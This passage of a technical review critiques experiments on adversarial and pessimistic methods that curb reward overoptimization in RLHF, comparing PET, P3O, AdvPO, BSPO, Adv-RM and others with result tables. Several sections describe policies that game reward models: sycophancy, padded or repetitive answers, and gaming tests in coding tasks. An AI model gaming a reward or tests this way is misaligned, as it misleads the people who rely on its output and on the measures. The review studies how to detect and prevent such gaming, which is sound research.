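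A second random seed changes little. Averaged over both seeds, the win rate against human-written summaries was 41.4% for unpenalized PET and 40.5% for the ordinary recipe, and the ordinary recipe's better seed equaled PET's worse one. PET's lead was clearer in direct comparisons, where the judge preferred its summaries 57.2% of the time. On film reviews, where the same model labelled the data and measured success, PET averaged 96.1% positive sentiment and the ordinary recipe 92.0%. Xu and colleagues give no divergences for the reviews, so those policies can't be compared at equal divergence.

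### P3O and PRPO

PET finishes updating the adversary before PPO starts. P3O, an algorithm from Gupta and colleagues, instead updates the policy and the adversary together. Its adversary controls a preference model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. This model compares the policy's responses with those of an opponent, a moving average of earlier policies. At each step, gradient ascent changes the policy to win more of these comparisons, while gradient descent changes the preference model so that the policy wins fewer. A KL penalty restrains the policy, and another penalty keeps the preference model close to its original fit to the data. PRPO works the same way but derives the probabilities from a reward model.

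Pessimism about preferences, unlike pessimism about rewards, can make a policy favor a response about which nothing is known. Suppose people always prefer response 1 to response 2, and the data contain no comparisons with response 3. In the worst case for a policy that always gives response 1, its opponent always gives response 3 and response 3 always wins. Gupta and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate, 25%, gives responses 1 and 3 half the time each.

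P3O's remedy is to keep the opponent close to the responses in the preference data. The language-model experiments relied on the opponent's KL penalty toward the reference policy to do this, because the reference policy was similar to the source of the data. Ordinary regularization therefore helps P3O's pessimism work as intended.

Gupta and colleagues tested both algorithms on summarization and on an assistant task. For summarization, they used a 770-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model. For the assistant task, they used 8-billion-parameter models. They used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge the responses. Their baselines included maximizing an ordinary reward with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO.

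The comparison did not hold divergence equal across methods, and tuning gave REINFORCE a strong KL penalty. On summarization, REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O and PRPO did, but its summaries became much longer than those in the data and scored lower with the judge. P3O and PRPO settled at about the average length of the summaries that people had preferred. Their higher scores are hard to attribute to staying near the reference policy, because these pessimistic methods moved further from it than REINFORCE did. If the tuning found REINFORCE's highest achievable score, P3O and PRPO also scored above anything REINFORCE could have reached by moving less.

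But the methods differ in more than pessimism. REINFORCE's objective rises in proportion to the reward, so overrating a response by ten points adds twice as much to it as overrating the response by five. PRPO passes the difference in reward through the logistic function. A response that scores five points above the opponent's wins with probability 0.993, and another five points add less than 0.007. This cap limits the gain from overrated responses whether or not there is an adversary.

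Another baseline, Nash-EMA, helps separate the cap from the pessimism. It also trains on preference probabilities, which can't exceed one, but has no adversary. On summarization it leveled off below P3O and PRPO and produced overly long summaries, so a cap alone doesn't seem to be enough. On the assistant task it did about as well as P3O and PRPO when each was compared with the reference policy, and it beat them in direct comparisons. But its answers were 40–50% longer, and more than half of them were lists. When Gupta and colleagues asked the judge to value concision as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO won clearly.

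### Staying within the data instead of near the reference

A KL penalty treats distance from the reference policy as a sign that the reward model is unreliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, replace distance with a direct check of whether the reward model's training data cover a response. They train one network both to score responses and to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. A token counts as supported if the predicted distribution gives it positive probability in its context, and a response counts as supported if all its tokens do. (A language model's output probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice the test needs a cut-off.)

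The algorithm, BSPO, changes the value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow each token. It gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep the ordinary estimate, although their value can fall if the current policy tends to follow them with unsupported ones. Once the policy has stopped using unsupported tokens, the values of supported ones equal those of ordinary reinforcement learning. The method is therefore pessimistic about responses outside the data but does not restrict the policy's choice among responses within it.

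A policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can be a poor guide to how well the reference supports its outputs. Suppose a policy always gives the same 100-token answer, and the reference assigns each token a probability of one half. The divergence is 69 nats, yet every token may be well supported. If a policy instead uses a bizarre token in one response out of a hundred, and the reference uses it in one out of a million, the divergence is only about 0.08 nats.

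Dai and colleagues tested the idea by pairing responses generated during RLHF with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses were supported and on 58.1% when they were not. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so the proxy is of little use on unsupported responses.

These averages don't compare responses at equal divergence. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on and the policy moved further from the reference, so distance may explain some of the gap in accuracy. Comparing both kinds of response from the same checkpoint would remove that difference. If support still predicted accuracy, it would be a better guide than KL divergence to where an adversary should lower rewards.

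Comparing final policies has the same problem. Dai and colleagues want to relax the limit on distance from the reference, so a successful BSPO policy could well end up further away than a KL-penalized one. A higher gold reward would then show that the policy moved far without harm. To show that the support check prevented the harm, they would also need the gold reward of an ordinary policy at the same divergence.

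### What equal divergence leaves unequal

KL divergence is most dependable for comparing runs of the same method. When Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. But reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms.

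This objection applies more strongly to pessimistic methods that change more of the algorithm. PPO on PET's frozen reward is the same algorithm as ordinary PPO, so a KL-matched comparison is reasonable. P3O and REINFORCE differ in their opponents, their objectives and whether the reward changes during training, so comparing them at equal divergence is less informative. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. The same plot could compare pessimistic and plain runs if the original reward model supplies the proxy score for both. An adversary's scores would not be comparable, because the adversary has changed the scale.

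Length also complicates the comparison, because the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences for its tokens. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 10 nats and a 150-token answer has 15. An adversary that removes a bias toward long answers can therefore lower the total without changing how the policy chooses each word. If researchers then match the totals, they allow the adversarial policy more change per token. The overoptimized policies in the experiments by Coste and colleagues wrote very long, repetitive answers, but repeated text adds little divergence, because once a passage starts repeating, the reference policy also assigns high probability to its continuing. Reporting average length and divergence per token alongside the total would show both effects.

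Published divergences are also estimates, and they depend on the formula used. Averaging the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities over sampled responses is correct on average but noisy, and can give a negative result. For their PPO runs, Coste and colleagues used half the average of the squared log ratio, which is close to the true value only when the two policies nearly agree. Because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, this formula gives at least half the square of the true divergence when applied to whole responses. An estimate of 150 nats, where they cut off most of their plots, would then mean a true divergence of at most about 17 nats.

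Coste and colleagues don't specify whether they applied the formula to whole responses or summed it over tokens. Summing over tokens gives large changes more weight than small ones. Suppose one policy always picks a particular word that the reference would have picked 1% of the time, and another always makes ten small changes, each to a word that the reference would have picked 63% of the time. Both have a true divergence of 4.6 nats, but summing over tokens gives an estimate of 10.6 for the first and 1.1 for the second. Whichever they did, their divergences aren't comparable with direct estimates, and two of their own methods could have equal estimates but different true divergences.

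Even with perfect measurement, two policies at the same divergence may have changed in different ways. Gao and colleagues point out that changes unrelated to the reward can add divergence without affecting proxy or gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially. Suppose the reference policy writes 8% of its answers as lists, the share that Eisenstein and colleagues found in their preference data. A policy that writes only lists but is otherwise unchanged has an obvious flaw, yet its divergence is only 2.5 nats. If a policy instead makes 20 word substitutions in every answer that don't affect quality, each to a word that the reference would have used 10% of the time, its divergence is 46 nats.

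A large divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the policy optimized the reward without restraint. An adversary that changes erratically could push the policy in random directions, which would increase divergence but slow the policy's progress in any consistent direction, including toward the proxy's errors. PET's reward is frozen, so this could not have happened in its run at 114 nats. It could have happened in P3O, whose preference model changes with every policy update. Scoring P3O's responses with a reward model fitted once to the original preferences would help settle the question, because a policy that had only moved randomly would score little better than the reference.

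## Ablations that remove the adversary

A removal ablation trains the full method and a copy without the adversary, then compares the two policies. Unlike a comparison at equal divergence, it doesn't require a measure of distance that is fair to both methods. However, everything else must stay the same when the adversary is removed, which is hard because adversarial methods often add other components too.

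### What the copy must keep

Many adversarial objectives subtract the reward of some reference responses, so the copy without the adversary needs the same responses. If the adversary generates training data, the copy needs the same number of extra examples from another source. Reward differences should have the same average size in both runs, because smaller differences can slow the policy or strengthen the KL penalty. Both runs also need the same compute, including compute used for tuning, and the same rule for choosing which checkpoint to evaluate.

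If the full method outperforms the version without the adversary, the adversary contributed something, but not necessarily through pessimism, because removing it also removes any incidental effects that the controls missed. A null result is easier to interpret, because if the policy does just as well without the adversary, pessimism can't explain the method's gain in that setting. Either result depends on which other components remain, since an adversary may help only in combination with another component, or a KL penalty may already prevent the errors the adversary would have prevented.

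### AdvPO's four comparisons

Zhang and colleagues ran unusually detailed comparisons for AdvPO, in which the adversary picks the worst reward weights from an ellipsoid around the estimated ones. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies with a KL penalty of 0.05 on Anthropic HH (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (Reddit posts with summaries). The reward models learned from human preferences.

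The AdvPO experiments included AdvPO, plain PPO, a version of PPO that subtracts the reward of the reference responses, and a version of AdvPO without the references. They also included a version of PPO that uses AdvPO's uncertainty estimate but penalizes each response separately. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and three people voted whenever its two judgments conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts.

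| AdvPO against | HH, win–loss | HH, net | TL;DR, win–loss | TL;DR, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 31.0%–20.0% | +11.0 | 75%–18% | +57 |
| PPO with references | 35.5%–25.0% | +10.5 | 55%–39% | +16 |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5%–30.5% | +6.0 | 74%–17% | +57 |
| PPO with per-response penalty | 36.0%–24.5% | +11.5 | 67%–30% | +37 |

The paper gives the HH margin over PPO with references as 10.0, but its win and loss rates differ by 10.5. With so few prompts, the net margins have standard errors of 5 to 6 points on HH and 8 to 10 on TL;DR.

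PPO with references is the proper control for the adversary because it keeps the reference responses. Neither of AdvPO's two margins over it reaches twice its standard error, but if the methods were equally good, margins this large would occur together only about 1% of the time. So AdvPO probably beats the control, though its margin on TL;DR is much smaller than its 57-point margin over plain PPO.

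### A reference term that should change nothing

Subtracting the references' reward should not affect plain PPO's optimum, because when the reward is fixed, the references' average reward doesn't depend on the policy. Zhang and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs. Yet AdvPO's margin over PPO on TL;DR fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO included this term, which suggests that the term made PPO much better.

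Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two versions of PPO directly, and win margins from separate comparisons can't be added. On HH, for example, AdvPO beat the per-response penalty by 11.5 points and the per-response penalty beat plain PPO by 6.5, but AdvPO beat plain PPO by 11.0, not the 18.0 those margins sum to.

Ratios of wins to losses give a rough estimate of how PPO with references would do against plain PPO. If each policy had a single quality score and the Bradley–Terry formula described the judgments, these ratios would multiply across comparisons. On TL;DR, AdvPO had 4.2 wins per loss against plain PPO and 1.4 against PPO with references, so PPO with references should have about 3.0 against plain PPO. We can check this method using the policy trained with the per-response penalty, which was compared with both AdvPO and plain PPO. Multiplying the ratios from those comparisons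 predicts that AdvPO would have 3.7 wins per loss against plain PPO on TL;DR and 1.8 on HH. The observed ratios are 4.2 and 1.6.

| Added to plain PPO | Wins per loss, HH | Wins per loss, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| References only (inferred) | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Adversary only (inferred) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Both (observed) | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The inferred ratios have standard errors of 30% to 45%, so only the large differences are informative. On TL;DR, the references seem to account for most of the gain, and the adversary seems to help only when they are present. That fits the theory, since an adversary without references wastes part of its budget lowering every reward equally. On HH, the adversary may matter more than the references, but both effects are small.

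Easier optimization could explain why the references help without an adversary. PPO's value function must learn to predict rewards, whose level varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to response quality. Subtracting a reference response's score removes much of this variation, so the value function has less to learn and early updates are less noisy.

Rescaling is another possibility. Zhang and colleagues may have rescaled the rewards in PPO with references to restore the original mean, as they did in AdvPO. If the subtraction had lowered that mean from 2 to 0.5, restoring it would multiply all reward differences by four, with the same effect on the optimum as cutting β from 0.05 to 0.0125. Reward scale evidently mattered in their set-up, because the policy did better once they stopped dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, which kept growing and so gradually shrank the rewards.

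### Imitation within AdvPO

AdvPO's remaining lead over PPO with references may not come from worst-case reasoning alone. AdvPO lowers a response's reward in proportion to eᵀM⁻¹g, where e is the response's embedding and g is the policy's mean embedding minus the references' mean embedding. Subtracting the references' mean raises the reward of responses that resemble the references, which in the synthetic experiments were the responses labellers had preferred.

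Zhang and colleagues attribute AdvPO's larger gains on TL;DR to its better references. PPO with references does not push the policy toward them, because its reference term is constant. Running PPO with a fixed bonus for resembling the references would show how much of AdvPO's lead comes from imitating them.

The references also complicate the comparison with the per-response penalty, which, as described, uses none. AdvPO's 37-point TL;DR margin therefore doesn't clearly support the proof that AdvPO is less conservative than penalizing responses one at a time. AdvPO without references is a closer match. By the inferred ratios, it did no better than plain PPO on TL;DR, while the per-response penalty had 1.7 wins per loss against plain PPO. On HH, AdvPO without references had 1.3 wins per loss and the per-response penalty had 1.2. These results don't suggest that choosing one worst-case reward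 for the whole policy works better than penalizing responses separately, although the TL;DR difference could be due to chance.

### Checkpoints and small divergences

Zhang and colleagues also chose checkpoints differently for the two methods. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. The experiment had only a learned reward, so if the policy overoptimized, this rule would tend to select a checkpoint past the peak in true quality. For AdvPO, they required a high validation reward without a continuous increase in uncertainty. Plain PPO could use AdvPO's rule without an adversary, so some of AdvPO's advantage may come from better early stopping.

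Zhang and colleagues tested overoptimization using synthetic labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, with 30% of the labels wrong, and trained for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty. Plain PPO's gold reward eventually fell while its proxy reward rose. AdvPO's gold reward stayed high and its policy's KL divergence stayed small, which they count as a success because the policy remained in "a reliable region".

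Incidental regularization would also keep the divergence small. AdvPO's objective subtracts b times a distance between the policy's mean embedding and the references', a penalty that plain PPO lacked. Uniform shrinkage could also keep the divergence small within a fixed number of steps if the rescaling didn't fully offset it. The relevant comparison is therefore with plain PPO's gold reward at the same small divergence, not at the end of its run.

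Uncertainty also stayed flat under AdvPO and rose under plain PPO. This is weak evidence, because AdvPO penalizes uncertainty directly and Zhang and colleagues chose the ellipsoid's size partly to keep uncertainty stable. Plain PPO on TL;DR provides better evidence that the estimate contains real information. Between steps 100 and 500, while proxy and gold reward still agreed, AdvPO's uncertainty estimate stayed low even though the policy was changing. An alternative estimate based on Gaussian processes rose sharply over the same steps.

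### An adversary that becomes a supervised loss

The method of Liu and colleagues, regularized preference optimization (RPO), starts from a similar game:

maximize over π, minimize over r: η · E[r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r)

Here y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from a baseline policy, L is the loss on the preference data, and η sets the strength of the adversary. If the set of reward functions is compact and satisfies a form of convexity, the maximum and minimum can trade places. Rearranging the usual optimum, π_r ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), then gives r = β · log(π_r/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, and substituting this for r leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

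ηβ · E[−log π(y₀|x)] + L(β · log(π/π_ref))

The preference term is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The term with y₀ is ordinary supervised training on the baseline's responses. The algorithm as implemented does not search for an unfavorable reward, so it has no adversary to remove. An ablation can only remove the supervised term, which leaves DPO.

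Liu and colleagues made this comparison with two models of about 7 billion parameters, using the preferred responses in the data as the baseline. RPO beat DPO in 56% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 for one model and 54% for the other, with standard errors of about 4 points. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks graded out of 10, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. These gains are small, and they can't be attributed to pessimism rather than imitation because the two are the same term in the derivation. If the baseline were the reference policy, that term would equal, up to an additive constant, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is a KL penalty with the two policies swapped.

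Liu and colleagues kept β the same in both runs, so DPO with a better β might have closed the gap. They argue that β changes only the size of DPO's gradient, whereas the supervised term changes its direction. This is true for a single preference pair, but across many pairs β also changes how much each one counts, so it can change the direction of the total gradient.

Liu and colleagues also report that preferred responses kept a higher probability under RPO, which they interpret as less overoptimization. But the supervised term directly raises that probability whether or not it reduces overoptimization.

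### An adversary that supplies training data

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, a method that uses its adversary before policy training begins. The adversary is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write responses that one reward model scores high and another scores very low. These become the rejected responses in new preference pairs, and above-average responses from the initial policy become the preferred ones. The researchers add about 1,000 pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the search against the new model.

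The policy then maximizes the new model's ordinary score rather than a worst-case reward, so a more accurate reward model could explain any improvement. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but such tests may contain few of the strange responses that a policy produces during training. Tamber and colleagues saw a similar pattern in reward models they trained on corrupted text. The most strongly trained one fitted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one, yet a judge preferred the policies trained with it.

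With an 8-billion-parameter policy and synthetic labels, Adv-RM raised the best gold reward only slightly and mostly reduced the later decline. The ordinary run peaked after about 50 steps, so stopping it there would have given nearly the same gold reward. With real preference data, policies trained on Adv-RM's reward kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary RLHF. Slower policy change could explain part of this difference.

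Most of the paper's ablations concern the search for bad responses. In the synthetic setting, 93% of Adv-RM's attacks scored above average on the target reward model and about two standard deviations below average on gold reward. The rate was 73% without the final filtering, 16% when the two reward models had equal weight in the search, and zero when the adversary no longer had to score highly on the target model. The search therefore does find real errors, which is necessary for the method to be selective.

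Two other ablations measured the resulting policy. The policy was best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and got worse with more, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another. A second round of search helped, but further rounds added little.

The closest thing to a control without the adversary is a baseline called RRM, which adds pairs whose rejected responses answer a different prompt. This supplies extra bad examples without searching for the reward model's errors. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong competitor, though less stable than Adv-RM, so the search seems to help. But the comparison controls for neither data nor compute. RRM added two to five times as many pairs as the original dataset contained. Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, and the difference would be enough to train 14 more ordinary reward models.

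The paper also reports that the correlation between reward-model disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 for the initial policy's responses and −0.70 for the adversary's. Penalizing disagreement throughout training would therefore mostly add noise at first and become useful only once the policy produced unusual responses.

### A gate trained on random examples

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report controls that come closer to separating selectivity from restraint. They first train a policy to exploit a frozen reward model, along with a classifier to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The classifier estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. They then train a new policy on the gated reward r · A^γ, where γ is 2 or 3 depending on the task, with a KL penalty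 toward the initial model.

One control retrains the reward model on the same exploits but omits the gate. Another keeps the gate but trains the classifier on randomly chosen negative examples. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three kinds of exploit: agreeing with users who are wrong, writing too much, and gaming the tests in coding tasks.

| Training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
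|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Gate trained on random negatives | 49.2% | 238 | 39.6% |
| Retrained reward model, no gate | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Full method | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Penalized PPO is the fairer baseline because the full method also includes a KL penalty. Relative to that baseline, retraining the reward model achieved about 60% of the full method's reduction in sycophancy and 45% of its reduction in code gaming. Much of the benefit therefore came from better training data for the reward model and did not require adjusting rewards during policy training.

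The gate trained on random negatives barely distinguished genuine responses from exploits. Given one of each, it ranked the genuine one higher only 58% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. It still achieved 16% to 26% of the full method's improvement over penalized PPO. Uniform shrinkage of the rewards could explain this. If the classifier returned 0.5 for every response, γ = 2 would cut all rewards to a quarter, which would have the same effect on the optimum as quadrupling β.

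The rest of the improvement required a working classifier. Across the eight versions Beigi and colleagues tested, sycophancy fell every time detection improved. A better classifier may also suppress more reward in total, so matching the average gated reward across versions would strengthen this evidence.

The changes in helpfulness are hard to explain only by the policy staying closer to the initial model. The initial model scored 44.8 on helpfulness and plain PPO scored 79.2. The KL penalty reduced sycophancy but lowered helpfulness to 70.1, and the retrained reward model scored 70.4. The full method reduced sycophancy much further and kept helpfulness at 78.6. A gate that only held the policy closer to the initial model should have lowered both sycophancy and helpfulness. The result therefore supports lowering rewards selectively, but not formal pessimism in particular, because the classifier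 doesn't compute a worst case over a confidence set.

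## Other regularizers that give similar gains, and regularizers that hide pessimism

An ablation can measure what an adversary adds to one method, but not whether a different method without an adversary would protect the policy just as well. If one does, pessimism isn't necessary for that protection, at least in that setting. That conclusion doesn't follow if the other method is also partly pessimistic, and some ordinary-looking objectives are more pessimistic than their derivations suggest.

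### Penalizing the gradient

The gradient penalty that Ackermann and colleagues use takes the place of the KL penalty:

maximize over φ: J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

φ stands for the policy's parameters, J for its expected proxy reward and γ for the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a language model, so they estimate the result from two ordinary gradients. They compute the gradient on a batch of responses, shift the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers reward, and compute the gradient again on the same responses. The change in the gradient, divided by the size of the shift, gives the correction. They then restore the original parameters and apply the combined update. In one experiment this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds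 it takes to generate the responses.

The penalty steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the proxy reward. A policy in a flat region should rarely produce two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, a proxy that jumps between them must be wrong, so flat regions avoid one kind of error. Suppose that in a share P of the policy's response pairs, the true rewards differ by at most a but the proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than a. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the proxy's preference loss then exceeds the true reward's loss by at least:

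2(σ(K) − σ(a))² · P

With K = 3, a = 1 and P = 0.1, this guarantees an excess of only about 0.01 nats, while guessing would give a loss of 0.69 nats.

The argument also shows only that steepness implies errors. A flat region can still be wrong, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model that overrates lists in every context would create such a region, because a policy that always writes lists keeps its high score when its parameters shift slightly. And the proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space with Gaussian noise around them, which doesn't describe text.

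The main test used Qwen 2.5 models, an open family, trained on AlpacaFarm instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the preferences and later judged the policies' answers against reference answers.

| Regularizer | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
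| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

They stopped every run early according to its win rate, so the gradient penalty's lead doesn't come from a late collapse in the other runs. They also tried five KL penalty coefficients for each of the two smaller models, but only two for the largest model, where the lead is 6.4 points. At 1.5 billion parameters they repeated the whole pipeline three times, and the gradient penalty won by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Its best learning rate was also higher than the KL penalty's, so it probably didn't win by taking smaller steps.

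Gao and colleagues likened the KL penalty to early stopping, but in these runs with the largest model, early stopping alone gave 44.2% and adding a KL penalty raised that to 52.8%. A fair plain baseline in this set-up therefore needs a tuned KL penalty as well as a good checkpoint.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, look more dramatic. One version of the reward uses rules to check the answer and its format. The other replaces the answer check with a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model. The table shows the share of test problems each trained policy solved.

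| Regularizer | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Here Ackermann and colleagues carried over a KL coefficient of 0.05 from other experiments without tuning it, and they didn't tune γ either. With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 7.9 points, so it was probably too strong. A tuned KL penalty might close part of the 12 to 17 points that separate the two methods under the judge. The gradient penalty also raised scores by 3 to 4 points when a rule checked the answers. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this gain to the unregularized policy focusing too much on easy formatting points. The penalty could also be improving optimization, in which case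 some of its benefit is unrelated to a reward model's mistakes.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried a modified KL penalty that replaces the reference policy with the current policy about every 200 steps. In theory, k such periods with coefficient β lead to the same optimum as a single period with β/k, but in practice no fixed β matched the resets. On the TL;DR summaries, with a larger reward model as the gold standard, the resets reached higher gold reward at the same KL divergence and raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Lowering β on a matching schedule helped, but less than the resets did. So a method can increase gold reward at a given KL divergence without an adversary, and even without changing the theoretical optimum.

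The gradient penalty also involves something like worst-case reasoning. Because γ and the size of the parameter shift were both 0.001 in the GSM8K experiments, the combined update was, apart from clipping, the gradient at the shifted, worse parameters. This is the central step of sharpness-aware minimization, which optimizes a model for the worst small change to its own parameters. The gradient penalty thus has something like an adversary, but one that disturbs the policy instead of the reward and does not take into account which responses the preference data cover. Its success is evidence against the need for a worst-case reward, but not against worst-case methods in general.

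### Guarding the sign of the advantage

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on cases where the reward model scores a response on the wrong side of its group's average, so the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

As in AdvPO, the reward is linear in the reward model's last-layer embedding, here called h, with weights w. The advantage of response j is then A_j = wᵀ(h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's mean embedding. An adversary may move w by a distance of up to ε, and it chooses a separate change for each response, always against the sign of the advantage:

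Ã_j = A_j − sign(A_j) · ε · ‖h_j − h̄‖

Multiplying A_j by 1 − ε/Δ_j gives the same result, where Δ_j = |A_j|/‖h_j − h̄‖ is the size of the smallest change in w that would flip the sign of A_j. Suppose one response has an advantage of 2 and lies 4 units from the group's mean embedding, while another has an advantage of 1 and lies 1 unit away. At ε = 0.4, their advantages become 0.4 and 0.6, so training now reinforces the second response more than the first. At ε = 0.6, the first response's advantage falls to −0.4, so training makes that response less likely.

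The method's weights exactly solve the worst-case problem, so the method is both worst-case reasoning and selective down-weighting. But the worst case concerns the direction of an update, not the value of a policy. When a response has a below-average score and that score is uncertain, the adversary raises the advantage, so the policy avoids the response less than it otherwise would. A pessimistic reward would instead lower the advantage and make the policy avoid the response more.

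The method also doesn't use the preference data, so its adversary, unlike AdvPO's, can move w equally far in every direction. It can detect a possible problem only by how unusual a response looks next to the others in its group. Ono and colleagues also set ε so that a fixed share of each batch, between 10% and 50% depending on tuning, has its advantage sign reversed, however good the reward model is. They do find that responses with a larger Δ_j more often have the same advantage sign under the gold model. This is encouraging, but a large Δ_j can just reflect a large advantage, whose sign is harder to get wrong.

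Ono and colleagues argue that a single adversary shared by all responses, as in AdvPO, can't separate reliable responses from unreliable ones because its penalty has only one direction. This overstates the problem because AdvPO's penalty still differs between responses.

They compared the method with plain Dr.GRPO and three pessimistic methods. One subtracts a penalty for ensemble disagreement, as Coste and colleagues did. The other two are AdvPO and BSPO, which they reimplemented. The table shows how often each final policy beat a reference response according to the gold model.

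| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Plain Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Sign robustness | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

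In the Pythia column, sign robustness beats plain training by 39 points, but stopping the plain run at its peak would have recovered about 35 of them. The plain run peaked at 55.8% before it collapsed, and the sign-robust run peaked at 62.1%. Stopping at the peak would also have put plain training ahead of the final AdvPO and BSPO policies, although their own peaks may have been higher. The 6.3-point gap between the plain and sign-robust peaks is about three times the plain peaks' standard deviation over three seeds, so sign robustness probably still has some real benefit.

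Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. They tried six settings of their own method's main parameter, four of AdvPO's and three of BSPO's, so the search slightly favored their method. A KL penalty also remained necessary, since gold reward collapsed at a coefficient of 0.001 with or without sign robustness.

### Caution inside a plain objective

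Large training runs often learn from responses that an older copy of the policy wrote, because waiting for fresh ones after every update is slow. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, argue that some algorithms for this off-policy setting work through implicit pessimism. By this they mean that the objective leads to a more conservative policy than its derivation suggests. With ρ = π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), where π_old is the older copy, they study the objective:

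maximize over π: E[A · log π(y|x) − (β/2) · (log ρ)²]

The expectation runs over π_old's responses, and A is the advantage. If each response could be treated alone, the best choice would be log ρ = A/β, the exponential form familiar from the KL penalty. But the probabilities must sum to one, and this constraint adds a term:

log ρ + τρ = A/β

The constraint on the sum determines τ, which introduces the pessimism. When τ is positive, the added term grows with ρ and limits the largest increases most, so at high advantages ρ grows roughly in proportion to A/β instead of exponentially.

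The sign of τ depends on the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. It is positive if the average of exp(A/β) over π_old's responses exceeds one. Adding a constant to every advantage therefore changes how cautious the policy is, although it normally leaves the optimum unchanged. The existing algorithm OAPL uses a baseline that makes the average exactly one within each sampled group. Sakhi and colleagues prove that the average over all groups then falls below one, which makes τ negative and the policy more aggressive than intended. OAPL's developers had avoided this in practice by computing the baseline with a much larger temperature than β, apparently without knowing why it helped. Sakhi and colleagues instead set the advantage to the reward minus the group mean, plus β, which guarantees that τ is at least one.

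In the earlier example with three responses, the objective with the shifted baseline gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23 at β = 1. The true reward is −0.12, compared with −0.94 under the ordinary KL penalty at the same β, and the KL divergence is 0.10. An ordinary KL penalty with β ≈ 2.5 reaches the same divergence with a true reward of −0.16. Nearly all of the improvement is therefore equivalent to using a larger β, and the small remainder comes from responding less steeply to high rewards, as a chi-squared penalty does. C still gets the largest boost. The method has no estimate of uncertainty and keeps the order of the advantages, so it can't single out an overrated response.

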